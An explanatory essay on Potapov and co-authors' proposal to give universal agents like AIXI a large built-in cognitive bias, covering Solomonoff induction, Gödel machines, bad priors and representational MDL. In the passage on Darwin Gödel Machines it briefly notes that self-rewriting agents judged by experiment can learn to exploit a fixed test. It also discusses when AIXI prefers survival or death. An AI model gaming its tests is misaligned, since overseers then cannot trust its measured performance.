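# Alexey Potapov and co-authors on cognitive bias for universal algorithmic intelligence

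## Universal agents, cognitive architectures and the gap between them

Universal algorithmic intelligence is the theory of idealised agents that can learn any regularity a computer program could produce, because they treat every possible program as a candidate model of the world. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) argue that such agents will stay impractical until designers give them a very large built-in bias towards the world we live in. This "cognitive bias" consists of prior knowledge about the environment and heuristics (rules of thumb that shorten a search), not the errors of human judgement that psychologists call by that name. Potapov and colleagues propose to treat perception, memory, planning, attention and other cognitive functions as the contents of this bias, and to add them without narrowing what the agent can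 learn.

Alexey Potapov, Sergey Rodionov, Andrew Myasnikov and Galymzhan Begimov belonged to AIDEUS, a Russian project in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many kinds of problem rather than one. Potapov, who led the project, had previously worked in machine vision. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile page, *Professor Alexey S. Potapov*, lists a doctorate in optoelectronic systems and the headship of an image-analysis laboratory at the Vavilov State Optical Institute. The preprint, dated September 2012, sets out a research programme in prose and leaves the mathematics to companion papers. Potapov and Rodionov presented one of these, *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013), at the AGI-12 conference in Oxford in December 2012 and posted it online the following June. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence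 (AGI-12)* lists the talk in the same session as two co-written by Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, the universal agent that the paper tries to extend.

### Probability from the length of programs

A universal machine can imitate any other computing machine when given the right program as part of its input. An ordinary computer is a universal machine if we ignore the limits of its memory. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used this idea to address an old problem in learning from data, which is how much probability to assign to each possible pattern before seeing any data.

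Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, a restatement from 2010, explains the answer by feeding random bits into a universal machine. Any particular program of *l* bits turns up with probability 2^(-*l*). The algorithmic probability of a string is the total probability of all the programs that output it. In the notation of Potapov and Rodionov:

$$P_U(\alpha)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=\alpha}2^{-l(p)}$$

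Here *U* is the universal machine, α is the string, and the sum runs over every program *p* that makes *U* print α. Solomonoff's version counts every program whose output begins with α, but excludes any that would still work without its last bit, so that padded copies of the same program don't inflate the total.

If a 100-bit loop prints a string of a million zeros, that string has a probability of at least 2^(-100). A record of a million coin tosses normally has no such short program, so its probability is somewhere near 2^(-1,000,000). Simple patterns therefore start with far higher probabilities than complex ones, though every pattern that a program can produce starts with a probability above zero.

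The length of the shortest program for a string is its Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K_U(\alpha)=\min_p\{\,l(p):U(p)=\alpha\,\}$$

The shortest program supplies the largest single term in Solomonoff's sum. Practical methods often keep only that program. Solomonoff considers this harmless when one model is much better than the others, but overconfident when several are about equally good.

All of these lengths depend on the reference machine, that is, on the universal machine or programming language in which one writes the programs. A pattern that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. The standard reassurance is the invariance result. Suppose that *u* is an interpreter, a program that makes machine *V* behave like machine *U*. Every program *p* for *U* then becomes a program for *V* if one puts *u* in front of it. The new program is longer by *l*(*u*) bits, so its term in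 the sum is smaller by a factor of 2^(*l*(*u*)), and it follows that

$$P_U(\alpha)\le 2^{\,l(u)}\,P_V(\alpha)$$

The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter *v*. Changing the reference machine can therefore change the probability of any string by at most a factor that does not depend on the string. Enough data will outweigh this factor.

The amount of data needed can be large, though, because the length of the interpreter sits in the exponent. An interpreter of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes, already allows a factor of about 10^301. By Solomonoff's convergence theorem, if some probability rule generates the data and the reference machine needs *k* bits to describe that rule, the expected sum of the squared prediction errors is at most about 0.35*k*. A change of machine that adds 1,000 bits to *k* raises this limit by about 350, which allows about 1,400 extra predictions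 that are each off by one half. That many errors matter little for a text file but could be fatal for an animal or a robot that has to act while it learns. Potapov and Rodionov emphasize that an agent may need to perform very many actions before its history is long enough to cancel an arbitrary choice of machine.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI, which the AIDEUS authors also write AIξ, turns Solomonoff's method of prediction into an agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes its existence as a series of cycles. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a_k*, such as moving a limb. The environment returns an observation *o_k*, perhaps a camera image, and a reward *r_k*, which is a number. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle *m*. It does not know what environment it is in, so it weighs all the computable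 ones:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to read from the right. AIXI takes every program *q* that reproduces its whole history of observations and rewards when given its past actions, and weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length. Each program also predicts what would follow from any future course of action, and AIXI uses the weights to average the predicted rewards. It assumes that at each later cycle it will pick the best action given what it has seen by then, so maximising and summing alternate in the formula, much as they do in a chess program's look-ahead. AIXI then performs the first action of the best plan and discards every program whose prediction turns out wrong.

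Suppose AIXI must choose between two levers, looks ahead one cycle, and has only two programs that still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so their normalized weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. Under the longer program, the left lever gives none and the right gives 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. If it gets no reward, the shorter program no longer fits the history, and AIXI switches to the right lever.

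AIXI has infinitely many programs to consider, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce more output. Hutter therefore calls AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. It is only "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure exists whose successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but without any indication of when they have settled.

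### Defining the target first

Nobody can run AIXI, but Hutter argues that it is useful because it defines the goal of AI, and the field has suffered from having no agreed definition. Most research, as he describes it, works from the bottom up by improving particular algorithms. He instead starts from a complete definition of rational intelligence and derives approximations from it, so that existing methods become limited versions of a single ideal. He expects most mental abilities to emerge from AIXI's one equation. The agent plans by looking ahead, its knowledge is contained in the short programs that fit its history, and its memory is the full record of that history. Hutter concedes that nobody has yet explored how short-term or hierarchical memory would arise from the equation.

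Hutter also pointed to MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI by Joel Veness and colleagues, which learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. He thought this had ended the complaint that the theory was only a theory. That seems generous, because the program gets its speed by considering only models that predict from a bounded stretch of recent history, a far smaller set than all programs.

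Solomonoff meets the complaint about incomputability head on. No fraction equals the square root of 2, he points out, and people use approximations to it all the time. He admits that the parallel is imperfect, since one can calculate how far a fraction is from the root, whereas no computable procedure gives a useful bound on the error of an approximation to algorithmic probability. He finds a closer match in the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through many cities: one can always tell which of two routes is shorter, and by how much, without knowing how far either is from the best. (This flatters his case a little. For travelling-salesman problems there are good methods for calculating a length that no route can beat.)

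His more interesting argument is that a complete predictor, one that can find any describable regularity, must be incomputable. For any computable method of prediction, one can build a sequence in which each new bit is the one the method considered less likely. The method is then wrong by at least one half at every step, forever, although the sequence follows a definite rule. So every computable predictor misses some describable regularity. The proof is sound, but its practical importance is unclear because it doesn't show that such sequences are common in our world.

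None of this deals with computing time, and Solomonoff's own figures show how long a search can take. He uses Levin search, which divides running time among candidate programs in proportion to their probability. If testing a solution takes a microsecond and its prior probability is 10^(-16), the search takes about 10^10 seconds, or some 330 years. If the system has learned enough from earlier problems to halve the code length of the solution, the probability rises to 10^(-8) and the search takes under two minutes. The halving is his guess, based on how well text compressors do on program files. His remedy for slowness is prior knowledge, which he would supply through carefully ordered training problems and through the choice of reference machine. He notes that this choice lets a designer insert any information about the data while the system stays complete. Potapov's group takes a similar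 position and cites him for it.

### Assembling a mind from parts

A cognitive architecture is a design for a mind built from interacting modules, such as memory, attention and planning. Soar and ACT-R are long-established examples. The most relevant here is OpenCog, an open-source framework that David Hart and Ben Goertzel presented in 2008 in a paper listed as a workshop paper in the AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers*. It provides a shared store of knowledge, a scheduler for cognitive processes, and a plug-in system that lets algorithms for perception, thought and control interact.

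The reasoning behind it starts from the brain. Hart and Goertzel, in passages that Potapov and colleagues quote, observe that no part of the brain is particularly intelligent alone, and that the parts reach human-level intelligence by working together in the right arrangement. AI research already had many capable algorithms but had done little to combine them, so "no one knows what level of intelligence could be achieved" by combining them properly. Hart and Goertzel present this only as a reason to try.

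In *CogPrime* (2012), which describes a design partly implemented in OpenCog, Goertzel thinks the main missing ingredient in AI is "cognitive synergy". *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, by Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, defines this as mutually helpful feedback between the processes that serve different kinds of memory. For instance, a reasoning process that gets stuck might call on a process that learns procedures. On this view, earlier combinations disappointed because their builders took components from separate research communities, with separate principles, and did not integrate them closely enough. Goertzel describes his case for human-level intelligence as a qualitative argument, and the project has remained a research programme. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) sets out a redesign, mostly from scratch, based on similar cognitive principles.

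### Starting from the universal end

Potapov and colleagues place universal models and cognitive architectures at opposite ends of a spectrum. Universal models can learn anything but would need practically infinite computing power. Cognitive architectures run on real machines, but their learning algorithms search Turing-incomplete model spaces, which are sets of possible models that leave out some computable regularities. For example, a learner that can only fit straight lines will never discover a repeating cycle, however much data it gets. They claim that combining non-universal functions cannot fix this, since the result will always be another non-universal architecture.

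They support the claim with a comparison from the history of computing. Before the theory of the universal machine, each automaton implemented a single algorithm. Computers became possible, they say, because of the mathematical idea of a machine that could execute any algorithm, and no collection of automata could have replaced that idea. In their view, universal AI should relate to present architectures as the computer relates to those automata.

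The comparison illustrates well what Potapov and his co-authors want, but it does not prove their claim about combinations. A universal Turing machine combines a finite control unit, which is not universal alone, with a tape, which computes nothing. Whether an architecture is universal therefore depends on its parts and how they connect. OpenCog is a hard case, since Goertzel means CogPrime to be "wholly general in principle" and faster at the tasks of everyday human life, and its components include one that evolves programs. The criticism applies better to systems assembled from standard pattern-recognition methods, the field Potapov knew best.

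There was little dispute that the gap existed. In the preprint, Potapov and colleagues quote Goertzel and Matthew Iklé, who wrote in 2011 that the mathematical theory of AGI "has not yet been connected with complex AGI architectures in any nontrivial way". They also adopt Goertzel's goal of "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", his term for the ability to reach goals in a particular range of environments with limited resources. They allow that making an architecture universal might achieve this, but they start with a universal agent and make it efficient by adding cognitive functions one at a time, as priors and search heuristics. The Oxford paper does this for representation, a program that rebuilds data from short descriptions.

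In terms of Solomonoff's weights, the condition that each addition must preserve universality means that a bias can lower a regularity's weight but not set it to zero. If a bias lowers the initial weight from 2^(-20) to 2^(-50), for example, the agent needs about 30 more bits of evidence to accept the regularity. If the bias removes the regularity from the model space, its weight is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it.

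## Why the authors think an unbiased universal agent would fail in practice

Potapov and colleagues claim that even if theorists repaired AIXI's known faults, the agent would still be useless in practice without a great deal of prior knowledge about the world.

### Bounding the computation

AIXI needs infinite computing power, but Hutter also designed a version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. According to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), AIXItl starts with a long set-up phase in which it searches all proofs up to a chosen length for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. In every later cycle, it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

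There may be 2^*l* such programs, so a cycle can take about *t* × 2^*l* steps, as Hutter notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). With *l* = 1,000, that is about 10^301 times as long as a single program is allowed to run. The factor stays the same however long the agent runs, so AIXItl still counts as optimal "up to a constant". Hutter knew a way to remove the factor, but it adds a fixed delay that is even larger. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes the algorithms in this family as impractical.

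Schmidhuber's answer was the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which works from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the goal and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine switches to a new version once the searcher proves that switching now would bring more expected reward than searching further. Since searching further includes every better version it might find later, the machine doesn't accept a small gain that would prevent a large one. It could in principle eliminate AIXItl's slowdowns, which Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10^1000.

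Potapov and colleagues object that an agent that learns from experience can seldom prove such things. A thousand observations of a door opening don't prove that it will open again. Schmidhuber had anticipated this objection. He argues that the proofs can be about probabilities, and that the machine only has to show which option has the higher expected reward, without calculating either reward. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time needed to make the change.

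Schmidhuber's reply works well for changes to the machine's own code. It is weaker for changes that help only if the world is a certain way, because the proof then needs axioms about the world. He says himself that useful proofs are easier to find when the axioms contain prior knowledge beyond what AIXItl assumes, which is quite close to what Potapov's group is saying.

Potapov and co-authors ask for a theory of "soft" self-optimization that doesn't depend on proof. Schmidhuber's group had already built something similar, a learner that changed itself freely and later undid any change that had not led to faster reward. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with experiment, testing rewritten versions of a coding agent on benchmarks and keeping an archive of those that work. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues accept a rewrite only if it passes a statistical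 test, which limits the chance of ever accepting one that is no improvement.

These systems support the authors' doubts about proof, and perhaps also their case for bias. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine runs on frozen pretrained models, so its search starts with extensive knowledge of code. But an agent judged by experiment rather than proof can learn to exploit a fixed test, a problem that *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses by evolving the tests along with the agents.

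### The cost of experience

Potapov and colleagues imagine a universal agent with the known theoretical faults repaired and as little bias as possible towards any particular environment. They call it Ideal Minimal Intelligence (IMI). With this term, they can discuss such an agent without having to defend a specific design. An IMI would improve itself and, with enough time and experience, become efficient in whatever world it inhabits.

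Even an IMI with no computational slowdown would have to perform too many real actions to gather the information it needs. It would probably have to repeat the whole of evolution, which the authors regard as a self-optimizing search. They offer no calculation, and the comparison may be too pessimistic. Natural selection is guided mainly by which organisms leave offspring, whereas an IMI would learn from everything it sees.

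The error bound from Solomonoff's convergence theorem gives a better idea of what bias can save. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001), states it exactly:

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\right]<\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here μ_t is the true probability that the next bit is 1, ξ_t is the predictor's probability, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment's true rule μ on the reference machine. The total squared error is below about 347,000 if that rule takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and below about 347 on a machine where the same rule takes 1,000 bits.

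This is an upper bound, and a predictor may do far better. It also covers only prediction, not the choice of actions, and it ignores computing time.

The program is shorter on the biased machine because the machine itself already contains knowledge about the environment. One could describe the environment on the original machine with an interpreter for the biased machine plus the 1,000-bit program. The shortest description on the original machine has 1,000,000 bits, so the interpreter must have at least 999,000. The agent doesn't have to learn this knowledge during its lifetime, but its designers or evolution must supply it. Potapov and colleagues accept this, and they expect a bias so large that the small universal core would be almost invisible beneath it.

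### What each cognitive function saves

The preprint argues that cognitive functions save an IMI computation or experience, but don't let it learn anything it couldn't learn without them. It argues this in prose, one function at a time, and for most of the functions it offers only a suggestion.

Perception is the authors' best-developed example. To find a program that generates a given image, an IMI would have to search among models of more than a million bits, which means far more than 10^100000 candidates. Natural perception avoids this search by describing images in terms suited to common regularities of the real world. The authors supply the mathematics for this example in their companion work on representation. They also claim that natural perception stays universal, since it can learn stimuli with "almost arbitrary regularities". This seems too strong. Nobody can see the rule behind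 a page of pseudorandom digits just by looking at it. People may find such a rule by reasoning, but then the universality belongs to the whole mind rather than to perception.

Planning shortens the search for actions. An agent with ten elementary actions that looks 20 steps ahead has 10^20 sequences to compare. If it instead chooses among ten ready-made routines of five steps each, four routines cover the same 20 steps, and it has only 10^4 sequences to compare. It can also adjust an earlier plan instead of starting again. Potapov and Rodionov had no criterion for which routines are worth having, so this remains an idea. The agent would also need to keep its elementary actions available, or it could never do anything that its routines leave out.

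An IMI stores its raw history and models all of it at once. Memory would let it keep, retrieve and adjust finished models. The authors suggest that semantic memory (general facts) holds representations, while episodic memory (particular events) holds the models built with them. They see knowledge as roughly the top level of perception, where descriptions no longer depend on any one sense. An IMI could discover such descriptions itself, but only through extremely long interaction with the world. The preprint has no mathematics for either memory or knowledge.

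Attention directs limited computing power to where it is most useful. Some mathematics for this already existed in Hutter's general problem solver, which divides its time among candidate programs and spends most of it on the one with the best proven running time. Potapov and colleagues add no mathematics of their own, and think a version of IMI with limited resources must be developed before attention can be modeled properly.

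The authors' discussion of motivation is more original. They consider an agent whose only goal is to survive, with one value for "alive" and another for "dead". Without prior knowledge, the agent cannot predict what leads to death, and it could learn this only by dying. A single agent therefore can't optimize such a goal, though evolution can do so across many agents. Pain, pleasure and emotions act as early warnings. Curiosity, which Schmidhuber had already formalized mathematically, can also help. But an agent built to maximize these signals will pursue them instead of survival, which sometimes requires enduring pain. The authors conclude that an agent needs either very strong initial bias or the ability to learn better values, a problem that researchers had only begun to study.

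Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later complicated the survival example. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the probability that it will die. AIXI therefore does have a prior belief about death. But they also proved that its confidence in its own survival increases over time, which supports the worry that it learns poorly about death from experience. Whether AIXI prefers to survive also depends on how its rewards are set. Death counts as zero reward, so an agent that expects only negative rewards prefers to die, but adding a constant to every reward can make the same agent prefer to survive.

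Other people are among the most complex things in an agent's environment. A built-in theory of mind (the ability to model what others believe and want) would save the agent from working them out from scratch. Social agents can also pass on parts of their models, policies and even values, so each benefits from what the others have learned. For language, the authors cite work on two-part codes, which separate the regular part of a model from the noise so that agents can send only the regular part. They leave open how words acquire their meaning. They want all of this to shift the agent's prior probabilities without excluding any model, but they do not say how.

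### Can limited parts make a universal whole?

The preprint's case against cognitive architectures depends on the claim that no combination of non-universal functions can be universal. This is false in general, because a universal Turing machine is a combination of non-universal functions.

Even if the authors mean learning rather than calculation, a universal learner can also consist of parts that learn nothing by themselves. For example, a counter could list all programs, an interpreter could run each of them for a while, and a checker could keep those whose output matches the data. Together they would eventually find any computable regularity, though extremely slowly. The interpreter can itself consist of a finite controller and a memory.

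It is true, more narrowly, that an architecture which only chooses among a fixed list of limited learners stays limited. A system that can fit only straight lines or repeating cycles, for example, will not discover the prime numbers. Many practical systems in 2012 were limited in this way.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Potapov and colleagues also doubt that AIXI is complete. They imagine two AIXItl agents playing repeated games of rock-paper-scissors and expect the one with more computing power to win. Yet a trivial program that chose at random would draw on average against either agent.

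AIXI has no reason to choose at random, because the expected reward of a random mixture is an average of the expected rewards for the separate actions and can't exceed the best of them. In rock-paper-scissors, if AIXI assigns probability 0.4 to its opponent playing rock and 0.3 to each of the other moves, it plays paper. An opponent that can reproduce this calculation plays scissors and wins.

The example exposes a real gap, but the authors go too far in saying that the stronger agent would "definitely" win. To predict the weaker agent by running a copy of it, the stronger one must consider programs that run for *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle. With *l* = 1,000, it needs a time limit about 10^301 times its rival's. A smaller advantage is enough only if there is some shortcut for predicting the rival.

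Hutter had identified a deeper form of the problem in 2009. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so when two AIXIs play each other, neither has a correct model of its opponent. He thought a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel prize or a Turing award. Randomness alone is much easier to add, and Schmidhuber had already extended the Gödel machine to hardware that acts at random. The gap is therefore a flaw for the designers of an IMI to fix, and it is weak evidence that an agent needs cognitive bias.

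### When more data does not help

Potapov and Rodionov expect that a long enough history will outweigh the choice of reference machine. According to the preprint, an IMI should likewise become efficient given enough experience. This is correct for prediction. For AIXI, Hutter wrote in 2009 that he expected the choice not to matter in any essential way, but that nobody had proved it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this cannot be guaranteed.

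One of their examples is the "dogmatic prior". Choose any computable policy π, a rule that tells the agent what to do after each possible history. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys π, but gives zero reward forever after the first disobedience. Now combine them:

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

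The new mixture is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight. But ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent obeys, so its observations cannot change their relative weights. The agent values disobedience at no more than ε/(1+ε), so it obeys as long as it expects more than ε from obeying.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the policy is always to pull the left of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 each time, while the right one would give 1. The agent values a pull of the right lever at less than 0.01, so it pulls the left lever forever and never learns that the right one gives more.

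The bias behind this is tiny. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the bad reference machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, which adds less than 3 to the total squared error in Solomonoff's bound. But unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

This strengthens the case for choosing a bias with care. "As little bias as possible" has no clear meaning until someone picks a reference machine, and no neutral one is generally accepted. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Hibbard had already shown how to build a machine that gives half the weight to a single chosen environment and almost none to the rest. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but report that an attempt to define a natural one failed.

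The same result makes a wrong bias more dangerous than the 2012 papers suggest. Their safeguard is to keep every possible model's weight above zero so that evidence can raise it again. The dogmatic prior meets this condition, but the agent still never collects the evidence. For example, a robot designed with an exaggerated fear of stairs may never lose it, because the robot stays on the ground floor and never learns what stairs are like.

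Leike and Hutter note that the problem disappears in certain simple environments where no mistake is permanent, if the agent looks ever further ahead. In the general case, one can make the agent explore more than would be optimal under its beliefs. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, and it approaches the best possible reward on average, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which is hardly a solution for an agent that must survive. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats bad priors as a limit on what AIXI can achieve.

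### A different definition of the goal

At the same Oxford conference, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), answered the problem of impractical universal agents in another way. Potapov's group keeps the standard picture, in which the agent and the world are separate and exchange actions and observations, and tries to make the agent efficient. Orseau and Ring change the definition of intelligence instead. Their agent is part of the world, which computes it, limits its time and memory, and can alter or destroy it. The best agent is the initial program, up to a fixed length, with the highest expected value:

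$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

The designers choose only π₁, the initial program. After that, the world determines each new state π_t, with probabilities given by ρ. The function *u* scores the history so far, and γ_t sets how much each moment counts.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that change by simple local rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it scores 1 for each moment that the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is one that avoids them for as long as possible. That program need not contain the goal of survival in any form. This answers the puzzle about motivation, because the designers can judge a program by how long it survives while the program is driven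 by fear, curiosity or anything else that works.

Orseau and Ring's definition also makes universality harder to achieve. If the world can read an agent's code, then for any agent there is a possible world that gives it no reward and rewards all others, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in every world. Bias is still needed, because finding the best program requires an estimate of ρ, the behaviour of the actual universe. They admit that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ, and recommend a universal estimate biased with all the relevant knowledge we have.

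## Adding a formal notion of representation to AIXI

Potapov and Rodionov's mathematics for perception starts from minimum description length (MDL), a method that statisticians and engineers already used to choose between models.

### Minimum description length

MDL selects the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the model itself and whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose a weather station stores 1,000 hourly temperatures at 8 bits each, or 8,000 bits. A 60-bit model of the daily cycle might leave deviations that take 3 bits an hour, for a total of 3,060 bits. A 2,500-bit model that also accounts for every passing cloud might reduce the deviations to 1 bit an hour, but the total would be 3,500 bits. MDL therefore selects the daily-cycle model, and in this way it avoids fitting noise.

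Potapov and Rodionov derive the rule from Kolmogorov complexity. They divide a program for the data α into a regular part μ, the model, and a random part δ, the deviations from it. The best model is then

$$\mu^*=\arg\min_{\mu}\,[\,l(\mu)+K(\alpha\mid\mu)\,]$$

where *K*(α | μ) is the length of the shortest δ that makes the reference machine print α when δ follows μ. If one reads each length as the negative logarithm of a probability, this is the same as choosing the most probable model by Bayes' rule.

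Although μ can in theory be any program, in practice engineers write a special code for each task, such as one that can describe only daily cycles, and search only the models that code can describe. This makes the search fast but the model space Turing-incomplete. Potapov and Rodionov asked whether a universal agent could use MDL the way engineers do without this restriction.

### What separate descriptions waste

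Engineers also save work by analysing each item separately, although this repeats any information the items share. A vision program, for example, analyses one image at a time, whereas AIXI looks for programs that produce its entire history.

Suppose ten images share 1,000 bits of structure, such as the way light falls on solid objects, and each has 100 bits of its own. Described separately, each image takes 1,100 bits and the ten take 11,000. If one program holds the shared structure, the total is 1,000 bits for that program plus ten descriptions of 100 bits, or 2,000. In general, Potapov and Rodionov expect that

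$$K(\alpha_1\alpha_2\dots\alpha_n)\approx\min_S\Big[\,l(S)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(\alpha_i\mid S)\Big]\ll\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(\alpha_i)$$

Potapov and co-authors call the program *S* a representation, a notion they take from David Marr's work on vision. Formally, *S* is a representation of a collection *A* if, for every item α in *A*, there are strings μ and δ such that *U*(*S*μδ) = α. The string μδ is the description of α within *S*.

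The representational minimum description length (RMDL) principle applies MDL at two levels. Within a given representation, the best model μ of an item minimises *l*(μ) + *l*(δ). The best representation *S* of a collection minimises its own length plus the total length of the shortest descriptions it allows for the items. *S* and μ can be merged into one model for a single string, but they are kept separate for a collection because *S* describes a class of problems and μ describes one case. The ten images, for example, need one *S* and ten different μ's.

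The definition alone is very permissive. An interpreter that accepts any program counts as a representation, and so does a list of the finished items. Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019), in *A theory of incremental compression*, found the same two extremes in a related theory, in which a "feature" is a function that rebuilds a string from something shorter. The second half of RMDL rules out the interpreter, because with it the ten images still take 11,000 bits. It does much less to exclude the list, because a program that generates all ten images and selects one by number takes about 2,000 bits plus 4 bits for each number, or roughly 2,040 in total. That total is barely worse than the good representation's, but the program has no description for an eleventh image.

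### Searching the history in pieces

To fit this into AIXI, Potapov and Rodionov first replace its weighted sum over all programs with the single shortest program that reproduces the history. In the notation used earlier for AIXI, with *x* for observations and rewards together, the new rule is

$$q^*=\arg\min_{q:\,U(q\,a_{<k})=x_{<k}}l(q),\qquad a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\max_{a_{k+1}\dots a_m}V^{q^*}(a_{<k}\,a_k\dots a_m)$$

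Here *a*_{<k} and *x*_{<k} are everything the agent did and received before cycle *k*, and *V* is the total reward that *q** predicts from cycle *k* to cycle *m*. The agent finds its best model of the world, tries every sequence of future actions on that model, and performs the first action of the best sequence.

They then cut the history into segments and look for a representation *S* and a short model *q_i* of each segment, so that *S* and *q_i* together reproduce segment *i* when given the agent's actions. If the parts add up to about the length of the whole model, the number of candidates falls from a product to a sum:

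$$2^{l(S)}\prod_{i}2^{l(q_i)}\quad\longrightarrow\quad 2^{l(S)}\sum_{i}2^{l(q_i)}$$

For example, suppose *S* has 20 bits and each of ten segment models has 15. A search for the whole model at once covers 2^170 candidates, or about 1.5 × 10^51. If the agent instead takes each possible *S* and searches for the ten segment models separately, it covers 10 × 2^35, or about 3.4 × 10^11. At a billion candidates a second, the separate search would take less than six minutes and the joint search more than 10^34 years.

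The saving applies only to the segment models, because the factor 2^*l*(*S*) remains. For the images above, where *S* has 1,000 bits, searching separately reduces the number of candidates from about 10^602 to about 10^332, which is still far too many to search. So an agent could not find a rich representation this way. It would have to build one in small steps or receive it from its designers, which is roughly the meaning of cognitive bias in the preprint.

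Franz and colleagues also blame the enormous running times of universal search on attempts to find an entire description at once, and they look for one short feature at a time. But they pair each feature with a second function that computes the shorter description directly from the data. For a string that begins with a long run of ones, this function counts the ones. A representation in Potapov and Rodionov's sense only rebuilds data from descriptions, so their agent still has to search for each description.

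### Levels of representation

Potapov and Rodionov point out that if the history were divided into segments with independent models, the earlier models would give no information about the next one, and the agent could not predict anything. It therefore needs a higher-level model that generates the sequence of segment models and continues it. *S* can then turn the predicted segment model into predicted observations. There can be many such levels, each describing the regular parts of the level below.

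An example from Franz and colleagues shows how this works. A string has runs of 100, 101, and so on up to 199 ones, each followed by a zero, for a total of 15,050 bits. The first level replaces each run with its length, which leaves 100 numbers of 8 bits, or 800 bits. The second level replaces this list with its starting value and the number of runs, which takes about 14 bits, not counting the programs that expand it again. The second level also predicts that the next run will have 200 ones.

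In Potapov and Rodionov's scheme, μ^(1) is the model of the data α within the first representation, μ^(2) is the model of μ^(1) within the second, and so on up to level *m*. The total length is

$$L(\alpha)=K_{S^{(1)}}(\alpha\mid\mu^{(1)})+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}K_{S^{(i+1)}}(\mu^{(i)}\mid\mu^{(i+1)})+l(\mu^{(m)})$$

Each *K* is the number of bits needed to recover one level from the level above. (The printed sum starts at *i* = 2, which leaves out the cost of recovering μ^(1) from μ^(2) and is presumably a slip.)

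To get the smallest total, the agent would have to choose the models on every level at the same time, which takes a lot of computation. Building from the bottom up takes far less, but it is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step without regard to later steps. Suppose a smudged handwritten word could be "clog" or "dog". The ink takes 180 bits to describe if the letters are "clog" and 188 if they are "dog", and each letter takes 5 bits. At the first level, the totals are 200 bits for "clog" and 203 for "dog", so the greedy method chooses "clog". But the sentence is about barking, so a higher level can encode "dog" in 6 bits and needs 18 for "clog". The totals are now 198 bits for "clog" and 194 for "dog", but the greedy method has already discarded "dog".

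For this problem Potapov and Rodionov borrow from adaptive resonance theory, Stephen Grossberg's account of how signals from higher and lower levels of a neural network settle into agreement. The agent keeps several candidate models on each level. Candidates on different levels support or suppress one another, and the agent retains the ones that fit together. The total-length formula measures the support. In the example, the first level would keep both readings until the sentence favoured "dog", but resonance cannot recover a reading that the first level never proposed. Potapov had applied the idea to machine vision in 2007, but the Oxford paper contains no algorithm for it and no experiment.

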